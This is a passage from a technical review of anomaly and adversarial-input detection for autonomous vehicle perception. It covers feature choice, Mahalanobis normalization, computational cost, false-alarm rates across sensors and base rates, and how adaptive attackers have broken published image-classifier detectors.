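With Swin-B, foundation training helped in every case. With ResNet-50, it helped with objects but made fog and rain harder to detect. Perhaps training on captions improves a network's features for objects more than for haze. The Swin-B comparison may overstate the effect of training, because the researchers joined features from the last three layers of Grounding DINO and don't describe doing so for the ImageNet version. Earlier layers tend to keep fine detail that the last layer discards.

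More training data did not guarantee better features. DINOv2 ViT-L/14 with a flow missed 88% of images in light fog and 70% in dense fog. Random scores would miss 95%, so the detector did little better than guessing in light fog. Grounding DINO with a flow missed 36% in light fog and 0% in dense fog. DINOv2's training data included Cityscapes and ACDC, a set of driving photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Training on such photographs may have made its features less sensitive to fog, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

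Even Grounding DINO, when fitted to clear ACDC images, missed 35% of the real rain images but no more than 8% of the images with fog, snow or darkness. The rain images mostly show wet roads, a subtler change than the artificial drops on the camera lens.

Features learned only from the normal driving data did worst. Autoencoders trained on Cityscapes missed between 56% and 94% of the Lost and Found images, depending on the code length and the score. The performance of signals from the perception network itself varied with the type of anomaly. GradNorm, a score based on the size of that network's gradients, missed 6% of images in dense fog but 94% of those with painted objects.

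In a practical test, the best combination, Grounding DINO with a flow, picked out images that were hard for perception. One network scored 43.6 on a standard measure of pixel labelling across all the Indian road images and 49.4 on the quarter the detector rated most normal. But the feature network processed only 16 images a second on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 64 for the smallest CLIP model.

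All these tests used natural or artificial shifts, not attacks, and a method that detects fog or lost cargo well may not detect altered pixels well. Krakover and colleagues' CLIP detector provides some evidence on attacks. It did much worse against attacks designed to find the smallest effective change.

The iCub measurements suggest one reason. The robot's detector used the same features as the classifier under attack, so a successful attack had to change them. If the detector's features come from a separate foundation model, an attack on the perception network doesn't have to change them much, and may affect them little more than random noise does. The advantage of a separate model is that an informed attacker has to control two sets of features instead of one.

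### Shapes and street scans from LiDAR

A LiDAR detector can measure errors in the three-dimensional points or work on features computed from them. Akahori, Iizuka and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Point Cloud Novelty Detection Based on Latent Representations of a General Feature Extractor*. They trained an autoencoder once, on computer models of ten kinds of object, and fed its 512-number code to several one-class classifiers. The test shapes came from another collection and had 2,048 points each. Each class in turn served as the anomaly, with the rest as normal data.

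With 14 classes, a one-class support vector machine on the codes had an average AUROC of 84.7%, compared with 64.7% for the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder trained on the normal classes and 57.2% for that of a variational autoencoder. In a smaller test with seven classes, both reconstruction methods scored about 40% on cars, so they usually rated a car as more normal than a normal shape. The best classifier on the codes scored 92.3%. An autoencoder can probably reconstruct a car's compact shape well without having seen a car, while the thin legs of a normal chair may cause large errors.

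The feature extractor did not need training on similar objects. One trained on 1,000 kinds of mathematically generated fractals did about as well as the one trained on computer models. The choice of classifier still mattered, and one of the four averaged only 68.6% on the same codes in the 14-class test. The shapes were complete, isolated objects, whereas a real LiDAR scan shows only the side facing the sensor, often with far fewer points.

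Work on street scans has mostly used semantic features, which a network learns by sorting points into known classes such as road, car and vegetation. In *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) train a network called LIDO to pull each point's features towards a typical vector for its class. A point looks abnormal if its features are far from every class vector or if the network is unsure of its class. Another part of LIDO learns to give normal points long feature vectors, so a short vector is also a sign of an anomaly.

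Such features can miss an object that resembles a known class. In *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore compared a semantic detector with one that rebuilds each point's features from six learned normal patterns. The second detector's anomaly score depends on the difference between the original and rebuilt features. They set both detectors to flag 0.1% of background points on STU, a set of real driving scans with unexpected objects on the road.

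The semantic detector missed 678 objects entirely, and the reconstruction detector found at least one point on 249 of them. The reconstruction detector missed 497 objects, of which the semantic detector found 68. Neither detector found the other 429. The reconstruction detector flagged 24% fewer points than the semantic detector in scenes without unusual objects.

This comparison does not isolate the kind of feature. Both detectors started from LIDO's pre-trained network, and both used artificial anomalies in training, so neither is strictly a novelty detector. The semantic detector was also unstable during training. Its average precision (precision averaged over all detection rates) fell from 87.3% to 63.9% between two points, while the reconstruction detector finished at 83.8%. Reconstruction's advantage may therefore depend on when training stops. But the objects that only one detector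 found are evidence that the two signals complement each other. With joint training and further processing, the combined system reached 90.0%.

### The length of the feature vector

LIDO's training makes the length of a feature vector informative, but in an ordinary image classifier the length can mislead the detector. Müller and Hein (2025) studied this problem in *Mahalanobis++*, using the class-based Mahalanobis distance of Lee and colleagues on 44 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. If the features of each class were Gaussian with the shared covariance that this distance assumes, vectors in a class would have similar lengths. In many of the networks, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes.

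As a result, the anomaly score largely followed the length of the feature vector, with long vectors scoring as abnormal and short ones as normal, whatever the image showed. Suppose the vectors of a class point roughly along the first axis, with mean (10, 0) and standard deviations of 5 and 1.1. A normal image with the long vector (20, 2) has a squared distance of 7.3, but an abnormal image with the short vector (3, 1.2) has only 3.2, although its vector points in a more unusual direction.

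The remedy is to divide every vector by its own length before computing the means and the covariance:

f̂ = f/‖f‖.

In the example, the second feature becomes 0.10 for the normal image and 0.37 for the abnormal one. If the feature now has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, it contributes about 1 to the squared distance of the normal image and 14 to that of the abnormal one.

Averaged over the 44 networks and five sets of abnormal images, this step reduced FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It also fixed a weakness with plain black or single-colour images, which the original score often accepted because they tend to produce short vectors. With a CLIP-based network, the detector failed 14 of 17 tests on such simple artificial images before the change and none afterwards.

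Three networks did worse with normalization. In two of them, a particular training recipe had already produced vectors of regular length, and FPR95 rose by almost 3 percentage points, for example from 21.0% to 23.9%. The third was a standard ResNet-50. Normalization also discards the vector's length, so the detector can't notice an input that changes only the length. Müller and Hein tested unfamiliar objects, textures and noise, so their results don't show whether normalization helps against attacks.

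### The case against classifier features

Normalization cannot restore information that a network never learned to keep. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this makes a classifier trained only on normal classes fundamentally unsuited to detecting new ones. A detector using its features measures whether they are unusual, not whether the input comes from a different source. In one of their experiments, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks had no reason to learn what separates cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than guessing.

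The iCub attack exploits the same weakness. An attacker can deliberately alter an image so that its features fall among those of another class, as the features of a dog image can fall among those of cat images by accident.

Li and colleagues separate the errors of the Mahalanobis score by cause. They train a linear classifier on the features of both normal and abnormal images, and attribute whatever it cannot separate to indistinguishable features. They then use the abnormal images to find the feature directions that help most, and recompute the Mahalanobis score with only those. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. The discarded directions had added irrelevant variation that obscured the useful signal.

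An engineer with only normal data cannot select directions this way. The best 32 directions for one set of abnormal images made detection worse on two others. Adding an "unseen" class to the network did not solve the problem either. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of unseen objects, recognised bottles and cans as unseen but did badly at recognising hamsters and mice as unseen.

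Performance improved only slowly with network size. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the linear classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect AUROC in a hard test with unfamiliar objects. It is too strong to call this loss irreducible, as Li and colleagues do. If abnormal features surround the normal ones on all sides, a distance score can easily separate them but a linear classifier cannot. Their results also suggest that much of the error comes from irrelevant directions, which a better score might suppress.

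They make a related argument against density models, separate from Le Lan and Dinh's point that density depends on the representation. Suppose normal readings have mean 0, anomalies have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Scoring by distance from the true normal mean gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Scoring by the reading itself, as if the normal mean were infinitely low, gives 92.1%, although this is a very poor model of the normal data. But this higher AUROC depends on knowing that anomalies lie above the normal mean. If they had a mean of −2 instead, scoring by the reading would give 7.9%, while scoring by distance would still give 85.5%.

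The case against classifier features is strongest when there are few normal classes and the anomaly resembles one of them. It is weaker for broadly trained networks, and Li and colleagues themselves recommend extensive pre-training over many classes. Classifier features can still detect particular faults well, as Keser and colleagues' results for dense fog show, but success on one kind of anomaly is poor evidence of success on another.

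### Choosing features and scores together

In most of these experiments, changing the features had a larger effect than changing the score. On Lost and Found, FPR95 varied by 56 to 72 percentage points across Keser and colleagues' 19 feature networks, depending on the score used. With the network held fixed, it varied by about 21 points on average across the five scores. Part of this difference arises because the range across 19 options tends to be wider than the range across five.

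Müller and Hein's results can be compared by standard deviation, which is less affected by the number of options. With their normalized score, FPR95 has a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points across the 44 networks. The averages of 15 scores have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, excluding one score that failed with nearly every network. Including that score would make the standard deviation across scores the larger of the two, so features matter more than the choice of score only among scores that work reasonably well.

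One network design, ConvNeXt-B, allows a direct comparison of FPR95:

| Training of the network | Original Mahalanobis score | Normalized features |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| Larger ImageNet set first | 33.6% | 24.3% |

The larger training set reduced FPR95 by about 20 points, normalization reduced it by about 10, and the two gains were additive. Some of the gain from the larger set may arise because it contains kinds of objects that count as abnormal in the test. Normalization requires one line of code and no new training.

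Whether new features improve detection can depend on the anomaly score. Jiang and colleagues changed their LiDAR network so that it learned to reconstruct features at two scales instead of one. Average precision fell from 60.4% to 55.0% when the score was the size of the reconstruction error, but rose from 63.8% to 72.9% when it was the Mahalanobis distance of the same errors. If they had tested only the first score, they would have rejected the better features. Keser and colleagues might likewise have rejected Grounding DINO's features if they had tried only the support vector machine.

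A good representation therefore has to respond more to the faults and attacks of interest than to ordinary variation, and arrange normal data in a shape that the score can describe. Engineers can check part of this with normal data alone, such as by comparing feature vector lengths with those a Gaussian model predicts. Checking the response to faults requires an assumption about what may go wrong. One simple test is to repeat the iCub measurement with fog, painted objects or adversarial changes, and compare how far each moves the features with how far they move between ordinary frames. This can expose features that barely move in response to a change, but a large movement does not prove that the detector will work, since the iCub attack moved the features a long way and they still ended up among normal data.

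## Cost and false alarms as data, classes and sensors grow

A detector with good features and a suitable score must still run on the vehicle's computer and raise no more false alarms than someone can handle. Adding training data mostly increases memory use and computing time, and engineers have good ways to reduce both. Adding features and classes makes normal and abnormal inputs harder to separate. Adding sensors increases the number of false alarms, and a faster algorithm does not reduce it.

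### Training samples

The table gives rough operation counts for n training inputs with D features each. The last column assumes a million inputs and 1,024 features.

| Detector | Training | Scoring one input | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | nD² + D³ | D² | 1 million |
| Gaussian mixture, K components | nKD² per round | KD² | 10 million for K = 10 |
| Nearest neighbours, exact search | none | nD | 1 billion |
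| Local outlier factor, exact search | n²D | nD | 1 billion |
| One-class support vector machine, s support vectors | at least n²D for the full kernel matrix | sD | at least 51 million for ν = 0.05 |
| Autoencoder, Deep SVDD, flow | n × network size × passes | network size | does not depend on n |

The kernel matrix of a support vector machine holds one similarity for every pair of training inputs. A million inputs give 10¹² entries, or 4 terabytes in 4-byte numbers. If each input contains about 1,000 numbers, a solver can cut the memory to roughly the size of the data, 4 gigabytes, by recomputing entries as needed, but computing the whole matrix once still takes about 10¹⁵ multiplications.

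Scoring takes a lot of computation because ν also sets a minimum number of support vectors. The weights of the training points add up to 1 and none can exceed 1/(νn), so at least νn of them must be above zero. With ν = 0.05 and a million training points, there are at least 50,000 support vectors, and comparing an input with all of them takes about 51 million multiplications. This is small compared with the roughly 4 billion that ResNet-50 needs to compute the features of one image, but it becomes a burden when the detector scores thousands of patches per image or runs on a small processor with simple features.

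Two standard remedies approximate the kernel. The Nyström method picks m training inputs as landmarks and describes every other input by its similarity to them. Random Fourier features use m random cosines instead,

z(x) = √(2/m) · [cos(ω₁·x + b₁), …, cos(ωₘ·x + bₘ)],

with Gaussian ω and uniform b, so that z(x)·z(y) is close to k(x, y). Either way an n × m table replaces the n × n matrix. For a million inputs and 64 landmarks, the table takes 256 megabytes, and scoring takes about 66,000 multiplications.

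Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo (2026), in *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection*, measured how much accuracy their detector lost on CIFAR-10 when the kernel was approximated. With the exact kernel, it had an AUROC of 98.2% and used 275 megabytes. With 64 landmarks, it had 97.8% and used 4 megabytes. Random Fourier features reached 97.1% with 4,096 cosines but used 252 megabytes, which saved almost no memory on a data set of this size. With 1,024 landmarks, AUROC fell to 86.4%, which the researchers attribute to the random choice of landmarks interacting with features that keep changing during training. The detector also trains on labelled anomalies, so a detector trained only on normal data, with fixed features, could behave differently.

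Yang, Kpotufe and Feamster (2021), in *An Efficient One-Class SVM for Anomaly Detection in the Internet of Things*, trained detectors on 5,000 samples of normal network traffic alone, from household devices or computers. They used 100 training samples to map each input to five numbers, by the Nyström method or a random projection, and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the result. Scoring was 9.5 to 22.5 times faster than with the baseline, and the models were 17 to 24 times smaller. However, the baseline was rather wasteful, since its model sizes match about 2,500 support vectors, half the training set, while ν = 0.05 could leave as few as 250.

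The compressed detectors kept at least 91% of the original AUROC on all seven data sets when the researchers tuned them with 75 labelled abnormal samples. Without those samples, the researchers set the kernel width by a rule of thumb. On one data set, the compressed detectors' AUROC then dropped from 99% to between 13% and 16%, while the uncompressed machine still had 99% with the same rule. An engineer with only normal data would have had no warning of this drop.

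### Shrinking a nearest-neighbour detector

Nearest-neighbour detectors are worth speeding up. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that one had an FPR95 24.8 percentage points lower than a Mahalanobis score on the same ImageNet network, at a similar speed. They used exact search on precomputed features. Approximate search, which checks only the most promising parts of the stored data, can take milliseconds even with billions of images, but this speed is for server hardware.

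The best-known way to shrink the stored data comes from factory inspection. PatchCore, the detector in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), stores feature vectors of small image patches and scores a new image mainly by its most unusual patch. To reduce the store, it builds a smaller set, called a coreset, by repeatedly adding the vector farthest from all those already chosen. Keeping 1% of the vectors lowered AUROC on a set of product photographs from 99.1% to 99.0% and cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds. Approximate search over the full store lowered AUROC to 98.0% and was still slower than the coreset. The test images had used less than 30% of the full store, so much of it was redundant.

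Choosing the coreset is also slow, because the work grows with the square of the number of patches (*LUMIN*, 2026). *Domain-independent detection of known anomalies* (2024) reduces the computation by building the coreset one image at a time, without storing all the features first. It reports an average AUROC of 98.7% for both this method and the standard one. *PaAno* (2026), a detector for time series, groups its stored vectors into K clusters and keeps only the cluster centres, or prototypes. With the average cosine score of Keser and colleagues, a single mean vector can replace the whole training set.

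Random subsampling is the simplest option, but in PatchCore's tests it did worse than the coreset because it can miss small clusters of normal data. On road scenes, *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) found that every sampling method did well given enough reference features, with the coreset slightly ahead. These accuracy figures don't measure a security risk of the coreset, which favours isolated vectors and so will probably keep any attacked frame that has slipped into the training data. A random 1% sample would drop that frame 99 times out of 100, but it would also drop most frames of a rare snowfall.

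### Feature dimensions

Adding features can make an anomaly that affects only a few of them harder to detect. Suppose the features are independent Gaussians and an attack shifts one of them by five standard deviations. This adds 25 to the average squared Mahalanobis distance. With two features, the squared distance of normal inputs averages 2, and the AUROC is 99.9%. With 1,024 features, the squared distance of normal inputs has a standard deviation of 45, so an increase of 25 is within ordinary variation and the AUROC falls to about 65%.

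Nearest-neighbour scores weaken for a similar reason. The squared distance between two random points with D such features has a mean of 2D and a standard deviation of √(8D), so its relative spread is √(2/D), which is 100% for two features and 4% for 1,024. Distances concentrate less in real data, where many features move together, and the concentration does little harm when an anomaly changes most of the features.

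The detector must also estimate a covariance matrix, which for 1,024 features contains 524,800 different numbers. The estimated matrix can be inverted only if there are more training inputs than features. With 2,050 Gaussian training frames, the average squared distance is about 1,024 for the training frames and about 2,050 for new normal ones, because the estimated matrix fits random variation in the training set. A threshold set on the training frames would therefore flag practically every new normal frame. With ten times as many frames as features, the average for new normal frames is still about 11% too high. Engineers can reduce this excess by projecting onto fewer features or by pulling the estimated matrix towards a simpler one, such as a diagonal matrix.

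### Classes and operating conditions

A detector that measures the distance to class means needs data for every class. Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, state that the amount of calibration data grows with the number of classes. Their detector projects an image's features (512 in the main tests) onto 16 random directions and finds the nearest class mean in that smaller space. It does this with eight different random projections and flags the image if too few of them give the same class. Fitting the detector requires clean, labelled images but no attacked ones.

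With about 400 clean images for ten classes, the random projections had an AUROC between 92% and 98% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN against attacks that sought any wrong label. A Mahalanobis detector adapted to clean data reached only 50% to 60%, probably because 400 images are too few to determine a covariance matrix for 512 features. With ten times as many images, it reached 83% to 90% on CIFAR-10, while the AUROC of the random projections hardly changed. Against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label, the AUROC of the random projections fell to 52% to 53% for the fast gradient sign method and 86% to 89% for the other attacks.

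Drenkow and colleagues tested their claim about classes by varying the images, not the number of classes. On mini-ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, AUROC fell to between 74% and 87% even with 2,000 clean images. The claim still makes sense for class means, because the error in each mean depends on how many images that class has. At 40 images per class, 1,000 classes would require 40,000 images. One covariance matrix shared by all the classes requires no such increase, but a separate matrix for each of 1,000 classes would require more than 512,000 images just to be invertible.

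More classes also leave less empty space where anomalies can stand out. *MOS* (2021) tested a baseline that treats an image as abnormal if the classifier's highest class probability is low. The baseline's FPR95 rose from 17% to 77% as the number of ImageNet classes rose from 50 to 1,000.

*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) derives such a decline for a score that adds up an input's closeness to every class. In its model, abnormal inputs centre on a point at distance α from each of k class means, and the class means are √2·α apart. An abnormal input is then closer to most classes than a normal input is, since a normal input is close only to its own. Each further class therefore raises the abnormal score more than the normal one. The average gap between the two is proportional to

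1 + (k − 1)·exp(−α²/2) − k·exp(−α²/4).

For α = 4 standard deviations, the gap disappears at about 56 classes. This assumes an unfavourable arrangement, with the anomalies in the middle of all the classes. A score that uses only the nearest class avoids the sum. Better features and scores also recover much of the loss. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Müller and Hein's normalized Mahalanobis score had less than half the FPR95 of the old baseline, although the two were tested on different networks and abnormal images.

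Operating conditions such as night, rain or engine load act like unlabelled classes. DODEM, for instance, did worst on engine data with six operating conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, includes a test in which images with harmless changes count as normal. All the methods did much worse on this test than on the usual one.

A single threshold can also spread false alarms unevenly. If 5% of normal frames come from night driving and their scores are generally higher, a threshold with an overall false-alarm rate of 1% may flag a fifth of all night frames and nothing else. A separate threshold for each condition would fix this, but each needs its own calibration set, with at least 999 frames for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

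### Sensor channels

Suppose six channels each have a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate. If the false alarms are independent, the probability that none of them raises an alarm on a normal frame is 0.99⁶, or 94.1%. The other 5.9% of normal frames set off at least one alarm. At 10 frames a second, that is about 2,100 falsely flagged frames an hour.

The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated false-alarm rate by the number of channels. With six channels and an overall rate of 1%, each detector gets 0.167%. This works regardless of how the channels depend on one another, because the chance of at least one alarm is at most the sum of the individual chances. Another option is to require alarms from two channels at once. The table gives the number of normal frames flagged per hour at both extremes of dependence.

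| Rule | Channels independent | Channels always alarm together |
|---|---|---|
| Any of six, at 1% each | 2,100 | 360 |
| Any of six, at 0.167% each | 360 | 60 |
| At least two of six, at 1% each | 53 | 360 |

Correlation between channels therefore lowers the false-alarm rate of the "any" rules and raises that of the voting rule. Real channels are partly correlated, since rain or a pothole disturbs several sensors at once while dirt on a lens disturbs one. Engineers have to use recorded drives to measure how often channels raise false alarms together, because this can't be calculated from each channel's separate false-alarm rate.

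Both ways of reducing alarms also reduce detections. If normal scores follow a standard Gaussian and an attack raises the mean score of one channel by three standard deviations, the Bonferroni correction lowers the detection rate from 75% to 53%. Voting detects such an attack even less often, because one of the five untouched channels would also have to raise a false alarm in the same frame, which happens 4.9% of the time if they are independent. Voting therefore suits faults and weather that affect several sensors, but is a poor defence against an attack on the camera alone.

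Smoothing over time has a similar weakness, because frames are rarely independent. If they were, reacting only to three flagged frames in a row would cut the 2,100 frames an hour to about seven. But if a flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, about 1,700 frames an hour still meet the condition. They come in bursts of ten frames on average, so an operator would see roughly 200 separate alarms an hour. The rule also delays a reaction by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels almost 6 metres, and it misses any attack shorter than three frames.

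For recorded data, engineers can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged frames that are normal. To keep this rate at or below q, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m frames, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags those k frames. Sharing one calibration set makes the p-values dependent, which invalidated Fisher's test. But Bates and colleagues prove that the dependence is positive, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why the procedure remains valid in that case. Detecting rare attacks still requires many calibration frames. With q = 10%, flagging only the one attacked frame among 100,000 requires its p-value to be at most one in a million, which takes at least 999,999 calibration frames.

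The number of decisions can also grow within one channel. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, ran a camera detector that scores every patch of an image. The usual test on Lost and Found counts only the road area, where the detector's average precision was 87%. Over the whole frame, its average precision was 0.2%, because buildings, plants and sky produced many false positives. A full-resolution image has 10,658 patches, so even a false-positive rate of 1% per patch would produce about 107 false detections per frame.

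### When attacks are rare

Most alarms are false if attacks are rare enough, even with a good detector. If a share π of frames is attacked, R is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

If one frame in 100,000 is attacked, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 1,000 false alarms and 0.95 real ones per 100,000 frames, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real. With six independent channels and no correction for multiple testing, about one in 6,200 is real. Perfect detection would improve the single-channel figure only to one in 1,000, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would improve it to one in 11 or 12. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 105,000, or one flagged normal frame every three hours.

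Stefan Axelsson made this base-rate argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that the field still has no clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate is. Even people who know about the problem can underestimate it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than the researchers had expected, which they later attributed to the rarity of real attacks. They preferred to keep the extra alarms and have analysts sort through them, which isn't an option for a car that must decide whether to brake.

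The assumed 95% detection rate is also generous. Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, tracked other road users in real LiDAR recordings and added an error of about 5 metres per second to one velocity reading per track. Their detector had an AUROC of 87.7%. It caught 53% of the altered tracks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 23% at a rate of 1%. At the 1% rate and the base rate above, about one alarm in 4,300 would be real. Fertig and colleagues consider the system usable within a strict false-alarm limit, which is reasonable for their purpose of collecting odd cases for the manufacturer to study later, but would not be for emergency stops.

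Attacked frames usually come in runs, so a detector can use much more evidence than a single frame provides before it raises an alarm. For example, one attacked frame in 100,000 could mean a single ten-second attack, lasting 100 frames, in 278 hours of driving. How far the extra evidence lowers the false-alarm rate depends on how long harmless disturbances last.

### Speed on embedded hardware

Published timings suggest that a well-built detector is fast enough for one channel. On a Raspberry Pi, the one-class support vector machines of Yang and colleagues took less than a millisecond per input and used 0.4 to 2.4 megabytes of memory. Compressed versions took about 0.04 milliseconds or less. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes an autoencoder for train doors that took 5 milliseconds on average and 8.9 at most on a Jetson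 AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles. It used 33 megabytes of graphics memory and 8 to 12 watts. The delay doesn't matter because a door takes several seconds to open or close.

Camera detectors need more computation, and the slowest step can be the scoring that follows the feature network. De Martino and colleagues adapted a detector that compares each patch with up to 1,000 prototypes for each of 19 classes. On a newer Jetson AGX Orin, it originally took 240 milliseconds per frame, mostly because it computed the final score on the CPU. After they moved that step to the GPU, replaced its formula with a precomputed table and compiled the whole program for the chip, each frame took 13 milliseconds and 0.44 joules at a width of 640 pixels, excluding image loading. On railway scenes with artificial obstacles, average precision was 39.5% at that width and 46.8% at 896 pixels,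 where a frame took 28 milliseconds.

Six such cameras, processed in turn at the lower resolution, would take 80 of the 100 milliseconds available at 10 frames a second, leaving 20 for the driving software. Large vision-language models, which can reason about what is odd in a scene, are much slower. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) reduced the inference time of a 7-billion-parameter model to about 500 milliseconds, so they propose running it once or twice a second alongside the main control loop. Storing a model's parameters with fewer bits can save time, but it needs testing on abnormal data. With one 4-bit format, the share of hazards that the model caught fell to 10.6%.

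## Tests against attackers who know about the detector

A detector can catch almost every attack in a laboratory test and still fail against an attacker who knows about it. *VoteAlign* (2026) compares eight detectors on ImageNet photographs that five standard attacks had altered by up to 3 brightness levels out of 255. The best detector flagged at least 99.48% of the altered images under every attack, and only 0.027% of normal images. But the comparison used the same altered images for all eight detectors, so none of its attacks targeted a particular detector.

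Usually many alterations to an input would make the classifier mislabel it, and the detector may accept some of them. The detection rate for uninformed attacks covers only the alterations that one search method finds.

### Designing the test

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows its type and training method, but not its parameters or exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows all of this. The limited-knowledge test is worth running only on detectors that stop the zero-knowledge attacker but not the perfect-knowledge one, because in all other cases its result follows from the other two tests.

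The test also needs a stated limit on the attack, such as the largest permitted change to a pixel, and an attack that targets the classifier and the detector together. *USAD* (2026), which compares whole sets of images statistically, gives its attacker full access to both. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses four joint attacks and tests every detector with the same images and random starting points, so that chance differences in these don't affect the ranking.

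Results are meaningful only at a fixed false-alarm rate. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) reports the share of attempts that both produce the attacker's chosen label and pass the detector when it flags 5% of normal inputs. A 94% success rate on this measure could mean that every attempt fooled the classifier and the detector caught 6%, or that 94% fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of them. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at 1% false alarms.

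An attack designed to evade the detector can still be weak. Bryniarski and colleagues explain that such attacks usually combine two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, in a weighted sum, and the search may make progress on only one of them. The result can be an image that looks normal to the detector but is still classified correctly. Researchers who test their own detector this way may mistake a poor search for a strong defence, so they should also report how often the attack fools the classifier, whether or not the detector catches it.

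### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, mostly on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Six did much worse than their designers had believed even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector, because the attack was stronger than the ones in the original papers. Against attackers who did know, five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

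The table shows five of them. Distortion is the average Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image, so a rise means the attacker had to change the image more.

| Detector | Uninformed attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% caught on MNIST | always succeeds, distortion up from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Second network reading inner layers | 81% caught on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | succeeds, distortion up from 0.169 to 0.227 |
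| Kernel density of the features | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | succeeds on MNIST, distortion up from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Random dropout | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% succeed, distortion up from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image first | undoes 80% of the weakest attacks on MNIST | succeeds, no extra distortion |

The kernel density detector is the closest to the novelty detectors described earlier. It compares an image's features with those of clean training images that have the predicted label. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against attacks not designed to evade it, because 80% of the altered images had a higher density than their originals. On MNIST, evading it required a distortion of 3.81, at which people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit. Keeping the detector secret gave no further protection, because an attacker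 who had only a separate sample of data, about 5% of the training set, evaded it with equal distortion.

The dropout detector runs the network many times with random units switched off and flags images whose label varies between runs. It caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They would have credited it with real security based on that result alone, but a better-designed attack then succeeded 98% of the time. They still considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, because the attacker had to change the images much more to fool it.

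### Later re-evaluations

Researchers have also broken most newer defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises two re-evaluations of defences in general, not only detectors. In the first, researchers found that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference worked by obscuring the gradients that attackers use, and they circumvented all seven. In the second, a later team broke all thirteen of the defences it examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020.

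Bryniarski and colleagues then attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken, and in each case reduced the protected classifier's accuracy to 0% and the detector's AUROC to below 50%. One detector relied on "honeypots", weaknesses planted in the classifier so that an attacker's search would find them and leave a recognisable pattern. Its designers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded. With the same limit on pixel changes and a 5% false alarm rate, the new attack succeeded every time. It still succeeded in 93% of cases when the detector was set to flag half of all normal images. The same detector had an AUROC of 99.4% against the fast gradient sign method.

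### A detector trained on attacks against itself

The most detailed recent test produced both a clear failure and a partial success. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to judge its labels. The anomaly score is 1 minus the probability the verifier assigns to the classifier's label. The verifier learns to recover the true labels of images altered to fool both networks.

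The researchers attacked each detector using its own score on the CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 image sets. For each test, they kept 1,000 altered images that received the attacker's chosen label. The table shows the share of these images that each detector caught at a 5% false alarm rate. In the first three rows, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels. In the last row, the attacker could change the whole image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3.0.

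| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Highest class probability | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Verifier | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Verifier, Euclidean limit | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

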